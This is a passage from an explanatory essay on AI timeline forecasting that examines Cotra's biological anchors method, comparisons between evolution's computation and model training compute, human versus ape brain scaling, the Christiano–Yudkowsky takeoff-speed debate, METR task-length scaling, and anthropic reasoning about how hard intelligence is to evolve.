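Karnofsky agrees with many of the criticisms of Cotra's method. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he says that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the method in her model, which is brute-force trial and error in one enormous training run. The model also leaves out both obstacles, such as a shortage of training data, and breakthroughs that could make the run unnecessary. He still finds it useful for judging which probabilities are reasonable.

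| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability in 2021 | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

The argument for a latest likely date is that once developers can afford one route to transformative AI, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. The argument holds only if the first route would work. In the dialogue, the character called Open Philanthropy describes its estimate as a "soft upper bound", and Yudkowsky replies that the design behind it would probably fail at any size. Karnofsky thinks something close to that design would probably work, given decades to improve the methods and training environments.

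Biology can't settle that disagreement, because evolution's success doesn't show that gradient descent will succeed too. The upper bound is therefore convincing only to people who already expect present methods to keep working. AI progress since 2021 has made that easier to believe, but that progress isn't biological evidence.

The lower bound is weaker, because no biological figure rules out an early date if better methods can bring the compute requirement below what a brain uses. Karnofsky similarly doesn't think the method should change the minds of people who expect AI soon for other reasons. His case against a probability above 50% for 2036 relies mostly on the lack of strong arguments for such an early date.

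Yudkowsky had called Cotra's estimate predictably too high while denying that it was even a soft upper bound. In the dialogue, the character representing Open Philanthropy objects that these claims are inconsistent. Yudkowsky concedes some of this. He then argues that the biological method gives very little information about dates and, separately, that his own view of AI makes Cotra's dates look too late.

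The word "bounding" also makes the original forecast sound more modest than it was. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, Cotra wrote that her results were most reasonably read as "a rough central estimate". Karnofsky had called her method the best available "best guess estimate" in an earlier post. Readers therefore had good reason to treat her median as a prediction.

### The assumption of growing hardware

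Alexander summarises a different objection from the blogger nostalgebraist, that Cotra's model is little more than the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computers improve for long enough, developers will be able to afford whatever compute AI requires, even if it is as much as rerunning evolution would take. The anchors would then add little to the forecast.

Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model is useful once we accept them. The meteor is a poor comparison, because the forecast date depends partly on the rate of hardware growth but not on the chance of a meteor. His better answer is that AGI now looks likely to arrive before Moore's law fails. If he is right, hardware growth doesn't have to continue for the rest of the century.

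The model's results partly support the charge. By nostalgebraist's figures, the model gives a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if computation becomes about 8.6 million times cheaper, as Cotra forecasts. If it becomes only about 860 times cheaper, the chance is 52%. If hardware doesn't improve at all, the chance is still 34%, because the model also includes growth in spending and better algorithms. Hardware growth therefore accounts for more than half of the 78%.

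Each extra factor of ten in hardware adds about six percentage points of probability, because Cotra spreads her estimates of the compute required so widely. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that they span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and questions whether they should make anyone much more certain about the date. A forecaster who knew nothing about brains and spread the probability evenly over 20 orders of magnitude would get five points for each factor of ten. Biology suggests where the range might begin and end, but the speed at which developers cross it depends on money, chips and algorithms. Nostalgebraist also warned briefly that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on very little research, and Alexander now considers that the model's most damaging weakness.

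## Whether training compute buys as much as evolution's computation did

In his objection, Yudkowsky assumes that an operation in training doesn't produce the same amount of ability as an operation in evolution. Developers have now finished enough large training runs to check this. If the two converted at a fixed rate, a forecaster could convert any period of evolution into FLOP and predict what a training run of that size would produce.

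### Evolution in seconds

Cotra made a simple check of this kind in 2020. She assumed that our ancestors together performed about 3e24 FLOP every second, a little less than in her worm calculation. AlphaStar's training took about 1e23 FLOP, which evolution would have performed in a thirtieth of a second. AlphaStar could beat professional players at StarCraft II, but if the two kinds of computation were equally effective, it should have been no more capable than the first tiny, jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

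The table repeats the check for other models, using the 1e25 FLOP per second from the worm calculation.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Equivalent time of evolution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 1.8e19 | 2 millionths of a second |
| AlphaStar | 1e23 | 0.01 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 3e23 | 0.03 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 2 seconds |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 50 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 1e27 | under 100 seconds |

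A hundred seconds isn't long enough for one worm to hatch and reproduce, let alone for worms to evolve. The time is still too short if we assume the lowest plausible number of worms and the lowest plausible computing speed for each. Evolution would then have performed about 1e23 FLOP per second, and Astra's training would equal less than three hours of evolution's computation.

The rate might be fixed without being one to one. Perhaps evolution always needed some enormous multiple of the computation that training needs, whatever the ability. Sight and language provide a rough test:

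1. The first vertebrates appeared about 80 million years after the first neurons, and could probably recognise objects by sight. At 1e25 FLOP per second, those 80 million years come to 2.5e40 FLOP.
2. An image-recognition network of the 2010s took about 1e19 FLOP to train. For sight, then, evolution used about 2.5e21 times as much computation as training did.
3. Language appeared near the end of the 600 million years, after about 2e41 FLOP. Dividing by the same 2.5e21 gives a prediction of 8e19 FLOP for a model that can use language.

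The predicted amount is about four times GPT-1's training compute, and GPT-1 could not hold a conversation. GPT-3, which wrote fluently, took nearly 4,000 times the predicted amount. The dates and the choice of models are debatable, but a forecaster who had worked out the rate from sight would have greatly underestimated the compute needed for language.

None of this weakens the upper bound, since models that do more with less computation stay well under it. It weakens Cotra's evolution anchor less than it might seem to, because the anchor concerns one critical ability, such as learning new skills from little experience. The anchor assumes that researchers' methods have hardly reduced the computation needed to find that ability, compared with simulating natural selection from randomly connected nets of a few dozen cells. A program that has spent 10,000 lifetimes on one game doesn't have that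 ability. Language models that pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt are better evidence against the anchor, though learning a task this way is far from learning a profession over several years.

### Why selection uses so much computation

Natural selection was a very wasteful way to search for intelligence. Cotra points out that the size of an animal population depends on how many animals the environment can support, not on how many the search needs, and she suspects that populations were far larger than necessary. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, because luck affects which animals survive.

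The noise matters most for small improvements. Suppose a gene raises an animal's chance of surviving from 50% to 51%. A researcher would have to follow about 20,000 animals with the gene and 20,000 without it to be fairly confident that it helps. Someone designing an artificial environment could directly test the ability that the gene improves, by giving each animal the same puzzle many times, and would need far fewer animals.

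Each test also provides very little information. Whether an animal leaves offspring is a yes-or-no result, which carries at most one bit, and counting the offspring adds a little more. The result depends on the whole genome at once, so it doesn't reveal which gene helped. A person performs about 1e24 FLOP by age 32 and contributes a few bits to selection. GPT-3's training used about 1e12 FLOP per token, and the model received a correction for every token. A worm takes far less computation to test than a person, but its survival provides little information about how to build a large brain.

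The human genome can hold about 6e9 bits. Dividing evolution's 1e41 FLOP by that number gives 1.7e31 FLOP per bit, more than 10,000 times the size of Astra's training run. This overstates the computation that went into humans, since the same computation also produced every other animal. But even if evolution had produced a million species with no genes in common, each bit would still have taken about as much computation as training GPT-4.

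Gradient descent gets much more information from each test than evolution does because it uses calculus to work out how every parameter contributed to the error. When GPT-3 processes a token, it performs about two operations per parameter. Calculating the corrections takes about four more, for the total of six used in the usual estimate of training compute. Without calculus, a developer could change one parameter, run the model again and see whether the error fell. Checking all 175 billion parameters this way would take 175 billion runs, while gradient descent gets the same information with about as much computation as three runs.

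That is a reduction of nearly 11 orders of magnitude, close to the ten that Yudkowsky attributes to gradient descent. The match is partly luck, because a population tests many mutations at once rather than one at a time, and sexual reproduction can combine the useful ones in a single animal. Evolution also adjusted a genome, which has far fewer settings than the brain has synapses.

Selection can work on anything that varies and makes copies of itself, including bodies, wiring plans and rules for learning, whereas gradient descent needs small changes in the parameters to produce small, predictable changes in the error. Cotra sees very little evidence that gradient descent could search well among compact, genome-like descriptions of a large brain. Gradient descent's advantage may also shrink if developers want an ability that takes years to show. A model learning a profession, for example,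 may get useful feedback only after long experience, as an animal does.

### A cheaper artificial evolution

Engineers who reran evolution could remove some of this waste. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021) imagines that computers had become 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) faster in 2016, so that the largest AI projects of the next five years could use 1e35 FLOP instead of 1e23. One of the five projects in the essay is a planet-sized virtual world, more realistic than any video game. Its creatures have genomes made of computer code, which they mix through sexual reproduction. By Cotra's estimate, rerunning evolution would take 1e41 FLOP, a million times the budget. Kokotajlo suggests several ways to close the gap:

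- Start with large-brained land animals that already reproduce sexually.
- Give the creatures advantages that nature never offered, such as coming back to life, passing on part of what their brains have learned, or growing large brains without needing more food.
- Prevent contests that help individuals but not the species, such as the race for larger antlers.
- Raise the mutation rate, and intervene when a species gets stuck.
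- Reward intelligence directly, for example with monoliths that hand out food to creatures that solve puzzles.

He compares the last idea to dog breeding, which changes animals much faster than evolution in the wild does. He gives a number only for the first idea, which he thinks would plausibly save at least one or two orders of magnitude.

Simulating a smaller population could provide the rest of the saving on its own. A mouse's brain performs about 1e12 FLOP per second on Cotra's figures. Simulating 100,000 such brains for the 210 million years since the first mammals would take 1e5 × 1e12 × 6.6e15 seconds = 6.6e32 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the budget. Giving all 100,000 animals human-sized brains for the last six million years would add about 2e34 FLOP, and the total would still be within the budget.

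But a small population produces fewer mutations for selection and is more likely to lose useful ones by chance. Kokotajlo's higher mutation rate would help with the shortage but also produce more harmful mutations. The calculation also leaves out the compute needed to simulate the world, and it starts from a working mammal. Nobody knows how to write a program that has a mouse's abilities, so a developer would first need some other way to produce one.

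In another of the five projects, developers would use gradient descent to train a language model with 1e17 parameters, build 50,000 different AI agents from it, and let each run for 100 million steps. They would then copy the best agents with variations and repeat the process for 50,000 generations, using about 1e35 FLOP. This seems a better use of selection, because gradient descent would already have produced most of the agents' abilities. One reader objected that such numbers sound impressive but give no basis for predicting what abilities 50,000 generations would produce.

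Artificial evolution works on small problems. Kokotajlo mentions that an evolutionary search designed antennas for a NASA spacecraft, and that they were much more efficient than the contractor's design and took less human effort. But an antenna has only a few dimensions to adjust, and a simulator can score each design accurately. Neither is true of an evolving mind, so the antennas are weak evidence that a millionfold saving is possible.

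### What the models inherited

The comparison with evolution may make AI models look better than they are, because a model that plays a game doesn't do what an animal does. AlphaStar has about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses, and it can't find food, avoid a predator or repair an injury. Most of evolution's computation went into animals that needed to do all of those things, so it is unfair to count all of it as the computation needed for one skill.

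This explains part of the gap, but probably not most of it. If only a millionth of the computation before the first vertebrates contributed to recognising objects, evolution would still have used 2.5e15 times as much computation for that purpose as the image-recognition network did.

Language models raise a harder problem because they learn from text that people wrote. The writers had brains that evolution built and knowledge that earlier generations had collected, and training compute doesn't include the computation that produced either. The text can also carry more information than a genome. If each of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens contained only one bit of new information, the text would contain 50 times as much information as human DNA can hold.

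We can at least put a rough upper limit on how much training compute human culture saves. Ten million people thinking for 300,000 years performed about 1e35 FLOP, and the larger populations since the start of farming at most roughly double that. Suppose a model trained without human text had to repeat all of this thinking to match Astra. Training it would take about 1e35 FLOP rather than Astra's 1e27, but 1e35 is still only a millionth of evolution's total. On this generous assumption, culture explains about eight of the 14 orders of magnitude between Astra's training and evolution.

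Inherited biology has no such limit. People's writing reflects abilities that are partly inborn, such as a sense of how objects move or what other people want. A model that learns to imitate that writing may acquire some of these abilities without repeating the evolution that produced them. In principle, this could account for the remaining six orders of magnitude.

Systems that learned without human text help separate these explanations. DQN learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, using about 4e15 operations by Cannell's estimate. Its success shows that training can take far less computation than evolution did even without human text, although people designed the games and DQN learned nothing else. Slow progress in getting robots to handle objects, a skill people have written little about, suggests that text does matter for some abilities. Human text therefore probably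 explains much of the saving in computation for language and reasoning, but little of it for vision and games.

If models learn very little from each example, their success must depend more on the huge quantity of human work in their training data. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay on the differences between brains and networks, argues that the evidence on how much they learn is contradictory. Developers train networks on several orders of magnitude more data than a person learns from, yet in narrow tests under equal conditions, networks seem to learn from small amounts of data about as well as people and animals do.

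The essay's examples include models trained on as much language as a child hears, and a comparison between a neural network's vision and that of chicks raised in virtual reality. The most relevant tests here take away the prior knowledge that people bring to a new task, which separates that knowledge from the ability to learn. If people without that knowledge do no better than machines, much of what evolution gave them was the knowledge. However, the essay covers these comparisons only briefly, and a narrow test may miss what makes human learning useful over months or years.

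According to the essay, other common explanations for the data gap don't work well. Human senses take in an enormous number of bits, but most are redundant, and deaf and blind people often have normal general intelligence. Children can choose what to learn, but they often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. No learning rule modelled on the brain has clearly outperformed the usual way of training networks. The essay guesses that brains generalise well because they have far more connections than they need, and proposes testing this by training networks with trillions of parameters on small, varied datasets.

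Some older evidence suggests that evolution also supplied a good way to learn. *Putting a bug in ML* (2018) simulated the part of a moth's brain that learns smells and trained the simulation to read handwritten digits from one to ten examples of each. It did better than several standard methods, including ordinary neural networks, and matched specialised methods that needed training on other data beforehand. Moths have never needed to read, so their inherited knowledge of smells can't explain the result. The wiring itself must help, at least when examples are scarce. But reading digits is easy by current standards, and the simulation doesn't show that the same wiring would be useful in a large model.

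### Bees, mice and models

A forecaster can compare a single brain with a single model instead of using evolution's total computation. In 2020, Cotra noted that her method implied the models of the time should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was consistent with what people observed. If her estimates of the computation needed had been ten orders of magnitude too low, the models should have been nowhere near as capable as a fruit fly, whose brain is about 100 times smaller than a bee's. If her estimates had been ten orders of magnitude too high, the models should already have matched primates or large birds.

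Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, tested the claim about bees more carefully. Shor used image classification from very few examples because researchers had given similar tasks to bees and machines. The task also requires a learner to apply what it knows to something new, which may matter for advanced AI.

The results for bees came from an experiment Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee entered a maze and saw a sample picture, then flew on and chose among four pictures, one of which led to sugar water. Over three days and about 80 rewarded visits, the bees learned to choose the picture identical to the sample. The researchers then offered new pictures. None was identical to the sample, and the right choice was the one from the same category, such as a landscape or a star-shaped flower. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, although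 nobody had trained them to recognise categories.

Shor compared them with an image classifier from 2019 that worked on pictures of similarly low resolution.

| | Honeybee | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Number of choices | 4 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 60% (equivalent to about 55% with five choices) | 72.8% |
| Computing speed used | 4e9 FLOP/s, for about a third of the brain | – |
| Time per picture | about 5 seconds | – |
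| Computation per picture | 2e10 FLOP | 2e7 FLOP |

The classifier was somewhat more accurate with a thousandth of the computation. Shor considered this broad support for comparing brains with models, since the uncertainty about a brain's speed is almost as large as the difference in computation. But the bee's figure depends on some loose guesses. It uses Carlsmith's properties of human neurons, and the five seconds were estimated from the length of the experiment.

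The comparison is also unfair to the bee, as Shor acknowledged. The developers had optimised the classifier for this one task, while a bee uses the same brain to fly, navigate and find food. A bee may recognise the right picture but still land on another one. One reader guessed that a fairer comparison would shrink the machine's advantage from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 20.

Recent research on bees may shrink the gap further. MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues (2025), in *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, modelled how bees' movements help them recognise patterns. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* explains that the movements produce clear signals that let a bee solve complex visual tasks with very few brain cells. If so, Shor's assumption that a third of the brain was working on the task may be much too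 high. A lower figure would bring the bee closer to the classifier.

A factor of 20 or even 1,000 is very small compared with the errors from using evolution's total. But the study measures only the computation that the bee and the classifier use to recognise a picture, and leaves out the classifier's training and the evolution that produced the bee. Shor thought that a bee's learning during its life is more like GPT-3's learning from a prompt than like GPT-3's training. On that view, training corresponds to evolution, and the study doesn't test how much computation the two take relative to each other. The result supports converting a brain's speed into a model's speed, but only for one insect and one task.

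The comparison with mice is harder. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) puts the human brain at about 86 billion neurons and the mouse brain at 70 to 100 million, roughly a thousandfold difference, but argues against comparing those counts directly with AI models until the models can do everything the animals can, which they still can't. *Adaptive Intelligence* (2024) uses a mouse exploring a maze as an example of rapid learning that AI researchers could learn from. But no mouse can write software or answer a doctoral-level science question. Karnofsky's size comparison put GPT-3 a little below a mouse. That was a poor guide to what GPT-3 could do with language, and almost no help in predicting when a machine would be able to live like a mouse.

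## What the growth of the human brain says about returns to compute

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only six to seven million years ago, and humans have since landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* reports that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a chimpanzee's an estimated 28 billion, and a gorilla's an estimated 33 billion.

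The difference in computation is much smaller. A human brain has three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and they are of the same kind, so it performs about three times as many operations per second. If people also spend twice as long growing up, a human childhood takes about six times as much computation as a chimpanzee's. GPT-4's training, by comparison, took about 70 times as much as GPT-3's.

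This seems to suggest that a small increase in compute can bring an enormous gain in ability. That simple version of the argument has already failed. The compute in OpenAI's training runs grew more than 50-million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-6 Astra, equivalent to tripling 16 times, and no single tripling produced a gain like the difference between chimpanzees and people. In more careful versions of the argument, extra neurons mattered only together with better algorithms, or only beyond some threshold.

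### A larger brain of the usual kind

In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) argued that the human brain's cell counts are ordinary for a primate. Researchers have often looked for something exceptional in the human brain because elephants and whales have larger ones. Her laboratory had developed a method of breaking brain tissue down into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in it.

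The counts showed that weight is a poor guide to the number of neurons. Among rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy, but among primates it is only 11 times as heavy. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain therefore has 3.7 billion neurons, more than twice the 1.6 billion in a capybara's 75-gram brain. The table applies both rules to a brain of human weight.

| | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Primate brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Human brain (measured) |
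|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Other cells | 46 billion | 112 billion | 85 billion |

The human brain has about 7% fewer neurons than the primate rule predicts. A follow-up study, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, found that the balance between the cortex and the deeper parts of the brain is also normal for a primate. Judging by cell counts alone, our ancestors apparently didn't need a new kind of brain.

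This supports the view that quantity matters, but it doesn't show that quantity was enough. The counts cover only large divisions of the brain and don't show how the cells connect, and two neural networks with the same number of parameters can have very different abilities. Researchers also disagree about the relative size of smaller divisions. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* puts the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, at nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees, while Herculano-Houzel says that modern measurements have overturned the idea that this region is unusually large in people.

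Comparisons with other animals make it harder to explain human ability by the number of neurons alone. If great apes follow the primate rule, a gorilla has about three times as many neurons as a baboon, but the gap in ability between them is smaller than the gap between people and gorillas. Herculano-Houzel suggests that because neurons work in combination, ability may grow exponentially with their number, or rise sharply past some threshold. Tripling the number of neurons would then matter more in a large brain than in a small one. That would explain the difference, but she doesn't test this conjecture.

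Elephants show the danger of extrapolating such rules to new animals. In 2009 Herculano-Houzel speculated that elephant brains follow something close to the rodent rule, which would give an African elephant about 23 billion neurons. She, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues later counted 257 billion (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014), three times the human total. But 97.5% of these neurons are in the cerebellum, and the elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as a human's. The location of neurons seems to matter at least as much as their total number.

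### Better algorithms and larger brains

Yudkowsky did much to popularize the chimpanzee comparison, but he doesn't think brain size explains most of the gap. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argues that the main difference was better algorithms. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if a fourfold enlargement had been enough to turn the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, into ours, the change would probably have taken much less time than it did.

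He infers the value of extra computation from the brain's energy use. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same thinking with 19%. If more thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain and use the energy elsewhere. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional neurons more valuable. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total.

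*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* mentions another possible explanation for the growth, that our ancestors overcame the energy limits that keep ape brains small. A species with a richer diet could afford a larger brain even if its algorithms stayed the same. The two explanations are compatible, but the second makes brain growth weaker evidence that each extra neuron had become more valuable.

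Yudkowsky also points out that people became intelligent without a hundredfold increase in brain size. He takes this as evidence against theories in which every further step in intelligence needs many times more hardware. He concedes that we can learn almost nothing from the fossils about what a larger brain would gain if its algorithms stayed the same. More computation might push an AI design past a threshold, as adding uranium can start a chain reaction, but he sees no good way to estimate how likely that is.

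### Whether selection favoured technology

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputes that the argument about apes applies to AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as the successor to the economist Robin Hanson in arguing for gradual progress. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world.

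Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans but have had almost none of our impact, which seems to count against steady progress. Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for building technology. Traits outside the target of selection, he says, can change abruptly even while the target itself improves steadily. Developers select AI systems for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise steadily.

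Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defends this with the example of a physicist who studies abstract algebra late in life and learns it very fast because of the mathematics they learned while doing physics. The physicist's skill in algebra jumps only because their goal until then had been physics.

Yudkowsky replied in comments published with a conversation between him and Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agrees that selection had other targets, but he thinks the human case is still evidence about what minds are possible. Brains that evolved to chip hand axes and outwit other people could also build nuclear power plants. Fairly few genetic changes to an ape must have made this possible, so he concludes that there are designs in which a small change extends ability to a huge range of tasks, and that AI developers might find one. He thinks Christiano shows that AI could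 take a smoother path, but not that it will.

Christiano also argues that developers value generality so highly that they will accept drawbacks to get it, so it should first appear in weak systems. Yudkowsky called this very plausible, but warned that such a system might improve rapidly once someone gave it 100 times more compute. Language models have since fitted Christiano's expectation fairly well. They could attempt almost any written task long before they could do most of them reliably, and they improved over several generations. But Yudkowsky had described GPT-3's generality as shallow, so he could still say that the deeper kind hasn't arrived.

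Yudkowsky thinks AI could gain a great deal from a small change in design, as our ancestors did, but he expects it to improve much faster than they did because programs can copy themselves, rewrite their own code and run on more hardware. Christiano accepts that human abilities grew abruptly but denies that AI developers select for the same things evolution did. They mostly agree about what happened to our ancestors, so more evidence about apes would do little to settle their disagreement over which parts of that history apply to AI.

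In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo splits Christiano's argument into two claims. He gives about 50% to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if selection had always favoured culture, and about 30% to the claim that developers will continually pursue whatever makes AI more capable. The second claim could fail because developers may overlook a simple breakthrough for years while computing power accumulates, then improve their systems very quickly once someone finds it. If the argument needs both claims and they are independent, Ngo's estimates give it about a 15% chance of being right. Ngo had nevertheless become only slightly more inclined to expect sudden progress, because he thought the two claims left out most of the relevant considerations.

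### Language and accumulated knowledge

Hanson and others attribute much of the jump in human ability to language and culture, and the timing supports them. For most of the past 300,000 years, *Homo sapiens* had no farms or writing. People then went from the first farms to landing on the Moon in roughly 10,000 years, without comparable growth in the brain. Comparing what a chimpanzee can do with what the space programme achieved therefore exaggerates what one human brain can do.

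Culture can also grow suddenly when the underlying abilities improve slowly. Ngo cites research by Lewis and Laland on how accurately learners copy a skill. If each learner copies it correctly with probability *p*, the skill survives for an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) learners, counting the one who gets it wrong. That is 10 learners at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. A species that becomes slightly better at imitation can therefore keep its discoveries much longer and build on them. One reader objected that catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow gradually.

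Ngo considers three reasons why other animals developed so little culture, with a rough probability that each is the main one:

- Culture may be of little use until a species has other abilities, such as accurate copying (40%).
- Selection may have missed its benefits, because it acts mainly on individuals and language needs both a speaker and a listener (45%).
- The necessary skills, such as using grammar, may be very complex and hard to evolve (15%).

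Christiano's argument best fits the explanation that natural selection was not optimizing for the benefits of culture. But if culture only becomes useful past a threshold, a developer who optimized for culture directly might still see a sudden gain.

If culture explains most of the jump, AI may not make a similar one, because language models already learn from what people have written. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had causes peculiar to evolution, because learning is lost between generations. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* warns against being too sure of the cause. Children today absorb far more knowledge than young chimpanzees, but that trait may have developed after the jump began. Assuming that early humans already had it is like concluding from modern chihuahuas that their wild ancestors were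 unusually loyal and harmless.

Yudkowsky doubts that culture is the whole explanation. He says that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. He also thinks people may have gained only a small part of what sharing knowledge could offer. The printing press brought great benefits long after speech and writing, and AI systems could transfer whole skills perfectly between thousands of copies. These are good reasons to expect further gains from sharing knowledge, but they don't show that AI will gain as much from more compute.

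### What ten times the compute buys in AI

AI offers a more direct measure of returns to compute, because researchers can compare many models instead of one pair of species. METR, which tests AI models, estimates the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* (2025) plots METR's results against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Across a range of models, ten times as much compute went with tasks about five times as long. Among four GPT models alone, the same increase in compute went with tasks 3.2 times as long, and a line fitted the points better.

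Neither figure isolates the effect of compute, because newer models usually have better training methods as well. Qwen2 72B used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks. The length of tasks models can do also correlated more closely with their release dates than with their training compute. The chimpanzee comparison has the same problem, since the brain's size and its algorithms changed together. Unlike evolution, developers can keep the methods fixed while training models of many sizes. One reader expected such an experiment to show a much closer link between compute and task length.

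GPT-5 shows how much methods can contribute. By the estimate mentioned earlier, its training used little more than twice as much compute as GPT-4's. If ten times the compute lets a model do tasks five times as long, doubling the compute should lengthen them by about 60%, but GPT-5 can do tasks many times longer than GPT-4 could.

This makes it risky to extrapolate the line, as the essay does when it estimates that tasks taking a person 100 years would need a model trained with about 1e35 FLOP. The essay estimates that a developer could perform at most about 1e31 FLOP in a year, using 500,000 of Nvidia's GB300 units. At the speed of Nvidia's 2026 test, that many chips would perform less than 2e28 FLOP in a year, so the essay seems to have counted whole racks rather than single chips. The extrapolation also depends on compute and methods continuing to improve in the same proportion as before.

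Even so, the measured rates provide a rough test of the chimpanzee argument. If brains gained as much from computation as these models did, three to six times as much computation would let people do tasks only about 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as those a chimpanzee can do. The real difference seems much larger, since people complete projects that take years. At these rates, making tasks a thousand times longer, from an hour to about half a working year, would take between 20,000 and 800,000 times as much compute. METR's tests were not designed for apes, but a gap this large suggests that extra neurons alone did not produce the human advantage, unless the returns to brain size rise much more steeply than the returns to compute in AI.

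The four GPT models lie close to a straight line on a log-log plot, which looks like smooth growth, but a jump between two of them could easily go unnoticed if they are GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Compute would then have grown by an average factor of 16 to 21 from one model to the next, which is a larger step than the one from chimpanzee to human.

Whether progress looks sudden also depends on what researchers measure. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 0.5% of its attempts. At 95% it finishes 8%, and at 99% it finishes 60%. Researchers who counted only finished tasks would see these modest gains in accuracy per step as a jump from useless to useful.

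Christiano proposes a test based on economic effects instead of scores. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky doesn't expect the slower doubling to come first, partly because regulations and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from changing the economy that much.

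## Whether our own existence hides how hard intelligence was to evolve

Evolution's total computation is an upper limit on the computation needed to produce intelligence only if another run of evolution would also produce it. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is poor evidence for that, because intelligent beings will always find that it evolved on their planet, whether this happens on nearly every planet with life or only one in a billion. Philosophers call this bias an observation selection effect.

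Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme cases. In the easy case, small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce something like people. In the hard case, workable designs are so rare that evolution finds them on only 1 in 1e1000 planets with life. We can't tell from Earth's history alone which case is true.

Suppose evolution uses 1e41 FLOP on each planet and one planet in a million produces human-level intelligence. A developer who reran evolution once would almost certainly fail to produce it. A million reruns would take 1e47 FLOP and still have only a 63% chance of success. A 95% chance would require about three million reruns. In the hard case, no conceivable computer would be enough, so the upper limit is useful only if we have reason to think Earth was not extraordinarily lucky.

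### Two rules for reasoning about our existence

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should also favour theories on which more observers exist, because you exist.

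Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you learn that your room is one of the first ten.

- With SSA, you start by thinking heads and tails equally likely. Everyone has a low room number after heads but only 1% do after tails, so you should now think heads 100 times as likely.
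- With SIA, you start by thinking tails 100 times as likely, because it creates 100 times as many people. Your low number cancels this out, and you end with even odds.

The two cases for evolution can take the place of the coin's two outcomes. Under SSA with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, our existence is no evidence either way, because every member of the class comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, however rare those planets are. Under SIA, our existence favours the easy case by 1e1000 to one, because that case produces 1e1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Other evidence favouring the hard case by a trillion trillion to one would make almost no difference.

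Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. We arrived late in Earth's habitable period and see no aliens, which would be odd if intelligence appeared quickly almost everywhere. Advanced civilisations might also run computer simulations containing vast numbers of people like us. A few civilisations could then produce about as many observers as many civilisations could, as long as the few used most of the available resources.

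Both rules have awkward consequences. Under SIA, if you give any probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, you must be certain that you live in one. SSA's answers depend on the choice of reference class. In the coin example, if the class includes only people who already know they are in the first ten rooms, the odds stay even. SIA's strong support for the upper limit is therefore only as strong as the case for SIA, and under SSA the question depends on evidence from biology.

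### Octopuses, crows and elephants

SSA does let us learn from traits that our existence didn't require. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* gives sonar as an example. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, since people could have evolved without bats or dolphins. Finding it here is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve.

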